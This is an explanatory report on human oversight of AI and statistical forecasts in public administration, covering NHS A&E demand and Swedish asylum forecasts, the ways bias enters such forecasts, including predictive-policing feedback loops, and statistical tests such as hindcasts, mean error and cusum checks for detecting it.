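# Human oversight of AI-generated forecasts in public administration

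## How public bodies use AI forecasts and what oversight of them means

An AI-generated forecast in public administration is a computer model's prediction of a future quantity, such as next year's asylum applications, a city's tax revenue or the number of people who will arrive at an emergency department next Tuesday. Officials use these forecasts to plan budgets, staff rotas and reception places, and sometimes to set the obligations of other public bodies. Human oversight means checking the forecasts and correcting, withholding or withdrawing any that look wrong or unfit for their purpose.

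Governments made forecasts long before they had AI, and they still use the older methods. A time-series model uses a formula to project a quantity's past trend and seasonal pattern forward. A machine-learning model learns from past data how a larger set of inputs, such as the weather and the day of the week, relates to the outcome, without anyone writing down the rule. Language models, which learn from text, can propose a figure when asked, but they can also support other forecasting work by turning reports into data for another model or drafting the briefing. The UK's official guidance on checking analysis, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), treats most AI as a "black box", a model whose inner workings its users cannot see or easily explain. The problem of oversight depends little on the kind of model, since a bad assumption does the same damage in a spreadsheet as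 in a neural network, though it is easier to find in the spreadsheet.

Most current uses are routine. Hospitals in England use a tool that predicts demand in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (December 2025) reports that the tool has 170 active users a month in 50 National Health Service (NHS) organisations. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the public register of government algorithms now has an entry for the supercomputer that the Met Office, the national weather service, uses to produce its forecasts. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) mentions several entries from the care sector, including a tool to help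 local councils forecast their spending needs. European Union bodies forecast irregular border crossings.

### Reading a forecast

Suppose that on 1 June a model forecasts 420 arrivals at an emergency department on 22 June, with an 80 per cent forecast range of 380 to 460. The single figure, 420, is the point forecast. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to, here three weeks. An 80 per cent range should contain the outcome four times out of five. If 451 people arrive, the point forecast is 31 too low, but the outcome is within the range.

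Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their forecast ranges, so it has to be measured over many forecasts. If the hospital looks back at ten such forecasts and finds six outcomes inside, coverage is 60 per cent instead of the intended 80. The ranges may be too narrow, in which case managers who staffed for the upper value ran short more often than they had reason to expect. The result may also be bad luck, since ranges with true coverage of 80 per cent will contain six or fewer outcomes out of ten about one time in eight, if the days are independent of each other. Thirty out of fifty would be stronger evidence that the ranges are too narrow, because chance alone produces a result that poor only about once in a thousand. A hospital with daily forecasts collects fifty outcomes in under two months, but an agency that forecasts annual asylum applications needs fifty years.

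### From data to decision

The first decision in developing the A&E forecast, before any data is used, is what to predict. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes the output as admissions, three weeks ahead, while the UK government describes it as attendance. Someone who attends with a sprained wrist goes home, but someone who is admitted needs a bed, so managers need attendance forecasts to plan shifts and admissions forecasts to plan beds. Whoever commissions the forecast can settle which quantity it should predict. Later accuracy checks will not reveal that a model is accurately predicting the wrong one.

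The next step is to assemble the data: past admissions, weekday patterns, public holidays and Met Office temperature forecasts. At this point analysts can decide how far back the record should go and how to treat abnormal periods such as the pandemic. Because the temperature inputs are themselves forecasts, an error in them carries over into the A&E forecast.

NHS England's data scientists built the model with Faculty, a private AI company, and with staff from nine pilot trusts (a trust is an NHS body that runs hospitals). People intervene in a model when they choose the method, when they decide which errors are serious, and each time they retrain it. They also choose what to compare its accuracy against. NHS England says the tool is roughly twice as accurate as a baseline model, and how impressive that is depends on the baseline.

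The forecast is broken down by age group so that a hospital can plan children's beds separately. Before anyone acts on it, a person who knows the hospital can compare it with recent experience and accept, reject or change it. Forecasters call such a change a judgemental adjustment.

Someone then has to brief the decision-makers on the output, and usually shortens it. For example, the briefing might give a range of 380 to 460 as "about 420" and leave out a caveat about a new strain of flu. The Government Analysis Function requires analysts to describe the limits on the use of their work, and expects the commissioner, the official who asked for it, to understand and apply them. The briefing may matter a good deal for the A&E forecast because the tool has 170 users in 50 organisations, an average of three or four in each, and everyone else who plans around the forecast gets it second-hand.

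The last step is the decision. Managers set shifts, find beds, or move capacity to planned operations when demand looks low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) usefully separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Here, the prediction is that 460 people may arrive. Whether to call in two more nurses is a judgement about cost, risk and what the nurses would otherwise be doing, and a manager can get it wrong even with a perfect forecast.

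*The AQuA Book* names four roles in this process: a commissioner, an analyst, an assurer who reviews the work and must be independent of the analyst, and an approver who scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer and confirms that the checks were adequate. It also asks for a log of assumptions that records who made each one, why, and who signed it off. The log matters because an assumption can change a forecast more than anything in the model.

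In February, Sweden's national migration agency, Migrationsverket (2026), forecast 28,500 asylum applications for 2027. Its next forecast was 5,500. The agency attributed the cut of 23,000 to one assumption, that a return programme whose participants could receive residence permits for up to two years would be in place by the time temporary protection for Ukrainians lapsed in March 2027. The example concerns assumptions rather than AI, but a machine-learning model would have needed the same assumption from the same people, because no past data contain the end of this protection scheme.

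Such forecasts then become inputs to other people's formulas. Sweden divides the people who need housing from a municipality among its counties. *Redogörelse för tillämpning av kriterier för fördelning av förslag på länstal 2026* explains that the calculation for 2026 started from the agency's July 2025 forecast of 6,900 such people. Whoever divides the 6,900 does not have the range and assumptions behind it unless someone has passed them on.

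### Totals and individual scores

A risk score is a prediction about one person or case, such as how likely a detainee is to come to harm. The same model can produce both scores and forecasts, but their errors behave differently. If a model gives each of 1,000 people a 10 per cent chance of needing a hostel bed, it forecasts 100 beds. That total may be exactly right even though the model cannot tell the people apart. Individual errors cancel in a total when some are too high and others too low. An error that all 1,000 cases share, such as one caused by a rent rise that the model misses, does not cancel, and it can make the total badly wrong without affecting the ranking of individuals.

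Governments also distinguish predictions about individuals from other predictions for administrative reasons. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. This requirement covers tools that score people but excludes models that estimate overall demand for a service or predict flood risk, rail use or staffing needs, because these are "not decisions about individuals". Departments may still publish records of excluded models voluntarily, and *The AQuA Book* also asks them to list their business-critical models at least once a year.

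The line is workable, but it doesn't show how much harm a forecast can do. An emergency department that is five nurses short on a bad night can harm patients whom no tool scored. The line is also not always clear. In February 2021, a statistical model helped to decide which patients joined the list of those advised to shield from Covid-19. The UK government treats that model as covered by the rule because, although it was a population model, it fed directly into decisions about named people.

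### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Effective oversight should make harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, an official who happens to notice an odd figure is not exercising it, though noticing is useful. An organisation has oversight only when it has given someone the job, trained them for it and included them in the procedure.

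The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which watches over data protection in the EU's own institutions, offers a similar definition. In the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. Oversight is "meaningful" if this involvement improves decisions instead of serving as a formality, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, two notions that overlap a good deal. More useful in practice are four conditions that the EDPS takes from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs

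1. a means of overriding the system,
2. the information to evaluate its output,
3. the agency to depart from it, and
4. intentions that fit the role.

All four also apply to forecasts, where the last deserves more attention than it usually gets. A finance director who can see every detail of a revenue forecast and has full power to reject it is still a poor overseer if next year's spending plans depend on a high figure.

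The timing carries over less well to forecasts. The EDPS wrote about decisions on individuals and concentrated on real-time oversight, in which a person can stop an output before it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues add systemic oversight, in which people monitor performance over many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight, in which they enforce legal and contractual duties. Systemic oversight matters more for forecasts because a model can drift slowly as the world moves away from its training data, and the drift may become clear only over twenty or so outputs.

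### Three arrangements

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite 2019 EU guidance in describing three ways for people to oversee an AI system. In one, called human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision. For forecasts, this means someone must approve each figure before it is published. This suits an agency that publishes a few national totals several times a year.

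Having a person approve every forecast does not suit the A&E tool. When NHS England had made the tool available to 123 trusts, a daily figure for each trust over three weeks would have come to 2,583 figures, before any split by age. Nobody can consider that many carefully before approving them. A human on the loop lets the system run, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. Staff might set alarm limits, such as the highest figure from the past five winters, and examine only the forecasts that cross them. This would miss forecasts that are wrong but look ordinary.

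In the third arrangement, human in command, people have authority over the system as a whole. They decide whether to use the forecast and for what, review its overall results and can end its use. A health authority might let its A&E forecast guide rotas but not hospital budgets, and review a full year of errors before renewing it. The three arrangements overlap. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions about a clinical trial, which is hard to distinguish from human in the loop.

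One approach is to match human oversight to risk, with a person approving each output (human in the loop) where risk is medium or high and monitoring the system (human on the loop) where it is low. This does not work for forecasts, because volume and stakes can both be high. People will probably need to control a large forecasting system's purposes, monitor its routine output, and individually approve the few figures on which a budget or an obligation depends.

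### Why forecasts are not like case decisions

Much of the thinking about oversight concerns individual cases, such as a radiologist reading a scan or a caseworker reviewing a claim. When there are too many cases to check, the EDPS discusses reviewing a representative sample. An annual forecast is a single output, so there is nothing to sample, and an error affects every town that used the forecast to plan.

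An aggregate forecast does not identify individuals. A person who loses a benefit because of a bad score receives a letter and can object, and the authority can tell from a large number of objections that something is wrong. A family that finds the reception centre full cannot connect this with a figure that an official approved fourteen months earlier. Some legal duties also do not apply to these forecasts because legislators wrote them for decisions about individuals.

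A radiologist in doubt can order another scan, but an official who approves a forecast for 2027 cannot check it against the outcome beforehand. The official has to rely on indirect signs of error instead. Gaube and colleagues' list of warning signs for AI systems in general includes several of these: output that departs from its usual pattern, disagreement with a sound outside benchmark, or a mismatch between present conditions and those in the training data.

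Some forecasts can never be checked because the conditions they assumed do not occur. By July 2026, an extension of temporary protection had overturned the premise of Sweden's earlier forecasts, and Migrationsverket (2026) now expected 3,700 asylum seekers in 2027 and about 10,000 applications for temporary protection. The agency will be able to check those two numbers early in 2028, but not the earlier forecast of 28,500, which assumed that the protection would lapse and that there would be no return programme.

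## How a forecast becomes biased

Systematic bias is error that keeps the same direction over time, or for one group or region. A model that forecasts 5 per cent too few emergency admissions one week and 5 per cent too many the next is inaccurate but unbiased. If its forecasts are 5 per cent too low every winter, it is biased, and averaging over more winters will not remove the error. Bias can enter at any step between the first record of an event and the figure that reaches a minister.

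### What the data record and miss

A model can learn only from recorded events. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) separates the recording of a crime into two steps: a person reports it to the police, and the police accept the report and enter it in their database. A crime can go unrecorded if either step fails. In an example from Kensington, police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. A model trained on those records would forecast too little crime for both groups.

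Migration data also have gaps. Agencies publish most of the data weeks or months late, according to the OECD's *What data are necessary to conduct the forecasting exercise?*, a guide for its mostly rich member countries. Faster sources tend to be less thoroughly checked. GDELT, a database that automatically codes the world's news every 15 minutes, under-reports events in regions with few news media, so anyone who uses it to forecast asylum applications may underestimate a conflict there. Records can also understate demand when capacity is limited. A reception centre with 900 places never records more than 900 residents, however many people needed a bed.

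A reviewer can see late figures, missing months and a sudden jump on the day a definition changed, but not events that were never recorded. Comparing forecasts with outcomes does not reveal these events, because the outcomes come from the same incomplete record. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to compare an area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. A difference is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure how much crime went unrecorded.

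The number of recorded events can also rise when the number of actual events does not. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) describes a simulation of Bolivia in which a victim's chance of reporting a crime depends on trust in institutions. A reform that increases trust in the police would then raise recorded crime even if no more crimes were committed, and a forecaster unaware of the reform may predict a crime wave.

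### A target that stands in for the real quantity

Often nobody measures the quantity that officials care about, so the model predicts something else. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate flu. It missed the 2009 pandemic and then over-predicted flu from 2011 to 2014. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) recounts that many people blame a change at Google, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

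Lum and Isaac studied drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on the police, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to US police forces, on the police records. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although it used no data on race and estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

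The survey estimates are imperfect because they apply national patterns to one city and place drug use where people live, which may not be where they commit the offence. HRDAG, the human rights group where Lum worked, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The survey could also be quite inaccurate without accounting for a 200-fold difference in arrests.

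In migration forecasting, the stand-in for the real quantity may be a legal category. Tschalaer, Xanthaki and Xanthopoulou point out in *Human Rights Risks of Migration Flow Predictions and Policy Implications* that international bodies such as the UN refugee agency and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, use different terms for migrants and refugees. It can also be unclear whether the data include undocumented people. Counts of border crossings have similar flaws. A reviewer can read the definition of the target, but needs a second source, such as Lum and Isaac's survey, to judge how far it is from the real quantity.

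### Groups with little data

Suppose that 20,000 people will apply for asylum next year, 1,000 of them unaccompanied children, and a model forecasts 19,700 people, including 700 children. The total is only 1.5 per cent too low, but the forecast for children is 30 per cent too low, and the country will be short of guardians and suitable housing. This can happen year after year. When a model has few past cases of a small group, its estimate for that group tends to follow the pattern of larger groups, and it will keep being too low if the small group is growing faster.

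The OECD's rule of thumb is that standard time-series models need at least 20 observations. A country that began counting a category once a year in 2015 will not have 20 until 2034. Until then, its analysts may need to supplement the data with expert judgement, which introduces the experts' own biases.

Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Tschalaer and colleagues, who assessed an EU-funded migration forecasting tool, write that asylum data largely lack figures on claims of gender-based persecution. They add that missing data on children or LGBTQI+ people can distort forecasts and leave services unprepared. They did not measure this distortion, and the missing data make it hard to measure.

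If a forecast is broken down by group or place, a reviewer can compare errors between them. *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (2024) does this for US counties, relating each county's forecast errors to its racial and ethnic make-up while controlling for age and underlying health. The method needs good records from many places, and it cannot help groups that the data do not record.

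### Errors with unequal costs

Training adjusts a model to minimize some measure of error. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (2017) observes that forecasters commonly use symmetric measures, which treat a forecast that is 100 too high the same as one that is 100 too low. In a public service, the two errors are seldom equally serious. Having too many reception places wastes money, but having too few may leave a family on the street.

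Suppose a missing place costs three times as much as an empty one, and a planner adds places one at a time. The next place saves 3 if someone needs it and wastes 1 if nobody does. It is worth adding as long as three times the chance that someone needs it exceeds the chance that nobody does. The two sides balance when the chance of need has fallen to 25 per cent. At that point there is a 75 per cent chance that the places already planned are enough, so the planner has reached the 75th percentile of the forecast. In general:

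percentile to plan for = cost of a missing place ÷ (cost of a missing place + cost of an empty place) = 3/(3+1) = 0.75

This quantile rule is a standard result about how much stock to order. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) states it for a seller who must order before knowing demand, and *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) gives a proof. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) writes the percentile as 1 − C/L, where C is the price of a unit and L is the loss from each unmet need. The two versions agree. If a place costs 1 and each unmet need is a loss of 4, failing to provide a needed place is a net loss of 3, and 1 − 1/4 is again 0.75.

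As an example, suppose that need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 800 and 1,200 places. Counting each empty place as a cost of 1 and each missing place as 3, the average results are:

| Places planned | Missing places | Empty places | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (median) | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 1,100 (75th percentile) | 12.5 | 112.5 | 150 |
| 1,200 (maximum) | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Planning for the median turns out to be as expensive as planning for the worst case.

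The rule assumes that the hundredth missing place is no worse than the first, which is doubtful once every hostel in a city is full. It also depends on the forecast's percentiles, which have their plain meaning only when the ranges are well calibrated, as the OECD's *How should forecasts be presented to policymakers* notes. If the range is too narrow, the stated 75th percentile may really be the 60th. The officials who answer for shortages and spending should set the cost ratio, rather than the modeller, because it is a value judgement.

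It is safer to add a margin to the plan than to hide it in the forecast. If an analyst reports the 75th percentile as "the forecast" without saying so, the forecast will be too high three times in four, and a planner who does not know this may add a second margin. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that whoever requests a forecast should specify in advance either the error measure or the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean or a particular percentile. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, and forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error.

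A poorly chosen error measure can reward biased forecasts. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process that generated the price, an optimist who always said 5 and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The pessimist's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. This is because a forecast that is too low can be out by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high can be out by thousands of per cent when the outcome is small. The example is extreme because the price was often close to zero, and the effect would be much weaker for a steady quantity such as hospital admissions. But Gneiting cites a 2007 survey of organisations in which 44 per cent of respondents used percentage error, and choosing between models this way will tend to favour low forecasts. A reviewer can find the error measure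 in a model's documentation, but a margin added out of caution and not recorded is harder to detect, because a faulty model can produce the same run of high forecasts.

### A change that past data do not contain

When a war, an epidemic or a new law changes how inputs relate to outcomes, a model trained on older data tends to err in one direction until enough new data arrive. The OECD's *Migration Anticipation and Preparedness* cites the flight of Syrians in 2015–2016 and of Ukrainians in 2022 as evidence that governments struggle to anticipate large displacements.

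Governments usually announce policy changes, but a statistical model needs them as numbers. Researchers have built databases that score how open or restrictive migration policies are. According to the OECD's guide to data, the most serious limitation of these databases for forecasting is that they are updated slowly. One of them, IMPIC, stops in 2010, and the latest European release of another, DEMIG, stops in 2020, so a model that relies on either has no information about a law passed this year.

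A reviewer will know about the war or the law, perhaps before any data reflect it, but not how large its effect will be. The forecast range may be a poor guide because analysts often base it on past errors, which arose under the old conditions. Averaging the possible outcomes does not solve the problem. If Sweden's two forecasts for 2027, of 28,500 and 5,500 asylum applications, had been equally likely, their average of 17,000 would have been wrong by about 11,500 whichever forecast proved correct. Officials would do better to see both figures and the assumption on which they differ.

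### Pressure for a convenient number

When a forecast is nearly ready, an analyst may have several defensible versions of it, with different start dates for the data or different assumptions about policy. A version that a minister would welcome has an advantage. The OECD reports that civil servants and modellers face short deadlines and high expectations, and that governments often do not publish their migration models. This is evidence of strain and limited outside scrutiny, but not of pressure to produce a particular number. The political optimism of some official budget forecasts is a clearer sign of that pressure.

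A forecast can become biased without anyone asking for a false figure. Suppose that coding mistakes in a revenue model raise the forecast as often as they lower it, and that analysts recheck the code when the forecast is embarrassingly low but not when it is comfortably high. They will find the mistakes that lowered the forecast and miss the ones that raised it, so even honest analysts will produce forecasts that are too high.

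A reviewer sees the chosen version of a forecast with a reason for each assumption, and each reason may be sound. Unless analysts have to keep the discarded versions, the reviewer cannot see them and so cannot tell whether the published figure was typical of the results or the most convenient one.

### When acting on a forecast changes the data

A forecast can also become biased after its release, through a feedback effect. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, in which police send patrols to places where a model forecasts crime. Lum and Isaac simulated a year of patrols in Oakland. They assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted areas and the rest widened, though nothing in the simulation changed how much crime people committed.

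*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to prove why this happens. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the only officer patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour. For example, the officer might find crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B.

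From an even start, B gains 11 balls for every 10 that A gains. B soon holds more than half the balls and so gets more than half the patrols, which increases its lead. The split could settle only if new balls arrived in the same ratio as those already in the urn, but the ratio of B's new balls to A's is always a tenth higher than that. In the long run every patrol goes to B, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would send about 52 per cent there.

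Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 52.4. The error grows when the areas differ more. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, the formula gives the busier one 59.9 per cent instead of the correct 56.7.

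Ensign and colleagues also propose that analysts correct the data by discarding crimes that officers discover, in proportion to each area's share of patrols. If one area gets 90 per cent of patrols and another gets 10 per cent, analysts discard 90 per cent of the crimes discovered in the first and 10 per cent of those in the second. In the model this restores the true proportions, provided that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. Unequal reporting biased the forecasts in a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, which Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Although the models used only victims' reports, they predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims reported less.

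Evidence from real patrols was more reassuring. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions that randomly assigned officers each day a map from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime rather than drug arrests, which made it much less exposed to the feedback loop. The trial ran for less than a year in each division and compared the algorithm only with existing practice, so it could not reveal a bias that both methods shared.

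Semsar and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. The older method of sending patrols to known hotspots also produced a feedback loop. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, so reviewers cannot infer its direction from another city's results.

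### The forecast that prevents what it predicted

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols guided by the algorithm were associated with a 7.4 per cent drop in crime at the average amount of patrol time. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that there will be 1,000 burglaries if policing stays the same. The police respond, prevent 74 and record 926. The forecast then looks 8 per cent too high, while a worse model that had forecast 926 would look accurate.

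The record contains only what happened after the police acted, but to judge the forecast, a reviewer also needs to know what would have happened otherwise. A trial can estimate this by varying the response at random, though the estimate may be imprecise. In one trial, crime fell by 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, and Brantingham and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for the larger drop with the algorithm. A study by the research organisation RAND found no decline in crime after police in Shreveport, Louisiana, adopted a similar tool, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A ministry with one national forecast for 2027 faces a greater difficulty, because it cannot both act on the forecast and ignore it.

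If analysts mistake prevented burglaries for a forecasting error and retrain the model on the 926 burglaries without recording the patrols, the model will learn that the same warning signs lead to less crime. The next forecast will be lower, the police may send fewer patrols, and burglaries may rise again.

Only some responses to a forecast cause this problem. Gerding and colleagues restrict their method to resources such as hospital beds and ventilators, which meet a need without changing how many people fall ill. They exclude vaccines because vaccines prevent illness. By the same reasoning, a hospital can usually check an admissions forecast it used to set staff rotas, but a forecast that led a government to close a border is much harder to check.

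### Statistical bias and unfair consequences

A forecast is statistically biased when its errors tend to fall in one direction. Whether the consequences are unfair depends on who bears them and what those people are owed. Statistical bias and unfairness can occur separately, but they came together in Oakland. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that Lum set out to study bias of "the ordinary statistical kind" and found that it could lead to unfair policing.

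A biased forecast may do no harm if officials use it only to divide a fixed supply. In an example by Gerding and colleagues, doubling the forecast for every region leaves the shares unchanged. They also scored real forecasts of US hospital admissions for 3 January 2022 by imagining that a government had used them to share 15,000 units of medical supplies among the states. One model, CU-select, was biased downwards, yet its allocation left the least avoidable unmet need of the ten models, 669 units. Another, JHUAPL-Bucky, was closer to the outcome in many states but left 1,358 units, because its estimates of the states' relative needs were less accurate. CU-select's bias would have mattered if the government had used the forecast to decide how much to buy.

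Unbiased forecasts can still have unequal effects. Suppose two towns each expect 100 people to need housing. In the first town, any number from 90 to 110 is equally likely. In the second, the range is 60 to 140, perhaps because the town has fewer past data. If each town gets 100 places, the average shortage is 2.5 places in the first and 10 in the second. Moving places from one town to the other would increase the expected total shortage. Checking the forecasts more carefully for bias would not settle whether the second town should get extra money, because that is a question of fairness.

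An accurate forecast can also be used for a wrongful purpose. Tschalaer and colleagues warn that states could use migration predictions to block a route with unlawful pushbacks, in which border guards force people back without considering their asylum claims. A reception agency could use the same predictions to prepare beds.

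## Tests that can reveal a biased forecast before it is used

Suppose an agency forecasts monthly asylum applications in two regions. It forecasts 1,000 a month for Region A, where applications average 1,000, and 400 for Region B, where they average 500. The national forecast of 1,400 is 6.7 per cent too low, which might look like ordinary error. But the forecast for Region B is 20 per cent too low, and about 100 more people apply there each month than the region has prepared for.

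Some tests detect bias by comparing past forecasts with outcomes. Others need no outcomes, so they also work on a forecast that nobody can check for another year.

### Hindcasts

A new model has no record of errors, so analysts create one with a hindcast. They pick a past date, train the model on data from before it, forecast the following months and compare the forecasts with what happened. Then they move the date forward and repeat. Zens and Bijak (2026) did this for all 27 EU countries in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*. They trained 57 models on 113 months of data and forecast up to six months ahead, then moved the window forward one month at a time until they had 100 forecasts per country at each horizon. The one-month forecasts ran from June 2017 to September 2025, so the test included the pandemic.

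Testing a forecasting model against past outcomes (hindcasting) reveals biases that would have appeared under past conditions, but not those that a future law will cause. Any gaps in the records also carry over to the test.

Later knowledge can also slip into a hindcast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A hindcast set in 2000 that uses the revised earnings relies on information no forecaster had at the time. Statistical offices revise migration figures too, so an agency should keep each month's data as first published.

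When many models are tried, the best one can look more accurate than it is. Zens and Bijak report the best of their 57 models for each country, but they chose it on the same 100 months that they used to measure its advantage, so part of that advantage is probably luck. An agency can avoid this by choosing a model on earlier months and testing it on later ones.

### Mean error by group and region

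Once there are errors to examine, the simplest test is to average them for each region, keeping the signs:

mean error = sum of (outcome − forecast) ÷ number of forecasts

A positive result means that the forecasts were too low. Over 12 months, Region B's mean error is 100. To judge whether this could be chance, analysts compare it with the residual standard deviation, which measures how widely the monthly errors scatter around their own mean. If that is 80:

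t = mean error ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √months) = 100 ÷ (80 ÷ √12) ≈ 4.3

With 12 months of data, an unbiased forecast produces a t-statistic beyond 2.2 in either direction one time in 20, and beyond 4.3 about one time in 800.

The same test on the national total would miss the problem. Suppose Region A's errors have a standard deviation of 150 and are unrelated to B's. The total's errors then have a standard deviation of √(150² + 80²) = 170, and t is only 2.0. If the forecast for A had been 100 too high, the two biases would have cancelled out in the total.

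The formula assumes that each month's error is independent of the last, which is often untrue. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5, twelve monthly errors provide about as much information as four independent ones. B's t then falls to 2.5, which is not convincing with so little data. Forecasts made several months ahead are especially likely to have correlated errors because they overlap, so one surprise affects several of them.

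### Adding up errors as they arrive

A year is a long time to wait for a verdict. The cumulative-sum check, or cusum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring industrial production, updates with every new error:

new sum = old sum + error − allowance, or zero if that is negative

The allowance keeps small errors from adding to the sum, and the check raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. For Region B, suppose the allowance is 40 (half a standard deviation) and the threshold is 320 (four standard deviations). If the error is 100 every month, the sum grows by 60 a month after the allowance is subtracted, and it raises the alarm in month 6, when it reaches 360. Real errors vary from month to month, so the alarm may come sooner or later. An unbiased forecast would set off a false alarm about once every 28 years on average. A second sum with the signs reversed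 detects forecasts that are too high.

The allowance makes small biases slow to detect. If B's forecasts were only 30 too low, the alarm would take more than three years on average to go off.

Napierała, Hilton and colleagues tried the method on asylum data in *Toward an early warning system for monitoring asylum-related migration flows in Europe*. They chose an allowance of one standard deviation and a threshold of two and a half. In a million simulations with no real change, the median time to a false alarm was 498 observations, or about 41 years of monthly data. Such cautious settings also delay the detection of real errors. With a steady error of 100, Region B's alarm would come in month 11.

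They ran the check on two monthly series, asylum applications in the EU and detected irregular border crossings. The first alarms came in these months:

| Country of origin | Applications | Border crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | January 2014 | December 2014 |
| Syria | February 2014 | May 2014 |
| Ukraine | February 2014 | September 2016 |
| Nigeria | May 2014 | July 2014 |
| Iraq | July 2014 | March 2015 |

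Nine of the ten alarms came before arrivals peaked in autumn 2015, which is a good result. But some of the early alarms may have come from people already in Europe who reapplied when conditions at home worsened, months before new refugees arrived. Many Iraqi and Afghan applicants had applied before. The border data also have a limitation, since they omit people who enter legally. Venezuelans can visit most EU countries without a visa, and border guards detained only eight of them for irregular crossing between 2009 and 2019. The application data, though, gave a first alarm for Venezuelans in May 2015.

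In Greece, the timing of the alarm depended heavily on the calibration period, the months from which analysts calculate the normal level. Weekly application data were available only from the 40th week of 2015, when numbers were already high. The normal level was therefore set too high, and the check raised no alarm until the third week of February 2016, long after the crisis had begun. A check using monthly data calibrated on 2008–2013 would have raised an alarm in January 2015. The choice of formula made little difference. A rival method, which uses a moving average that gives recent months more weight, raised its alarm in the same month in eight of ten cases.

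All of this was done in retrospect and on raw counts. A check on raw counts raises an alarm when arrivals move away from their past level, even if the forecast predicted the rise. To oversee a forecast, an agency should run the check on the forecast's errors, as in the Region B example. The agency needs other data for earlier notice. Barker and Bijak (2023), in *Could we have seen it coming?*, looked for warning signs in economic, geopolitical and demographic data, and aimed for up to six months' notice of the Syrian and Ukrainian arrivals. Anyone relying on such signs also needs to know how often they appear without a later rise in arrivals.

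### Coverage by group

Analysts can also check how often outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges in each region. Suppose each month's range is meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, and over 12 months ten of Region A's outcomes and six of Region B's fall inside. If B's ranges were accurate, a count of six or fewer would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

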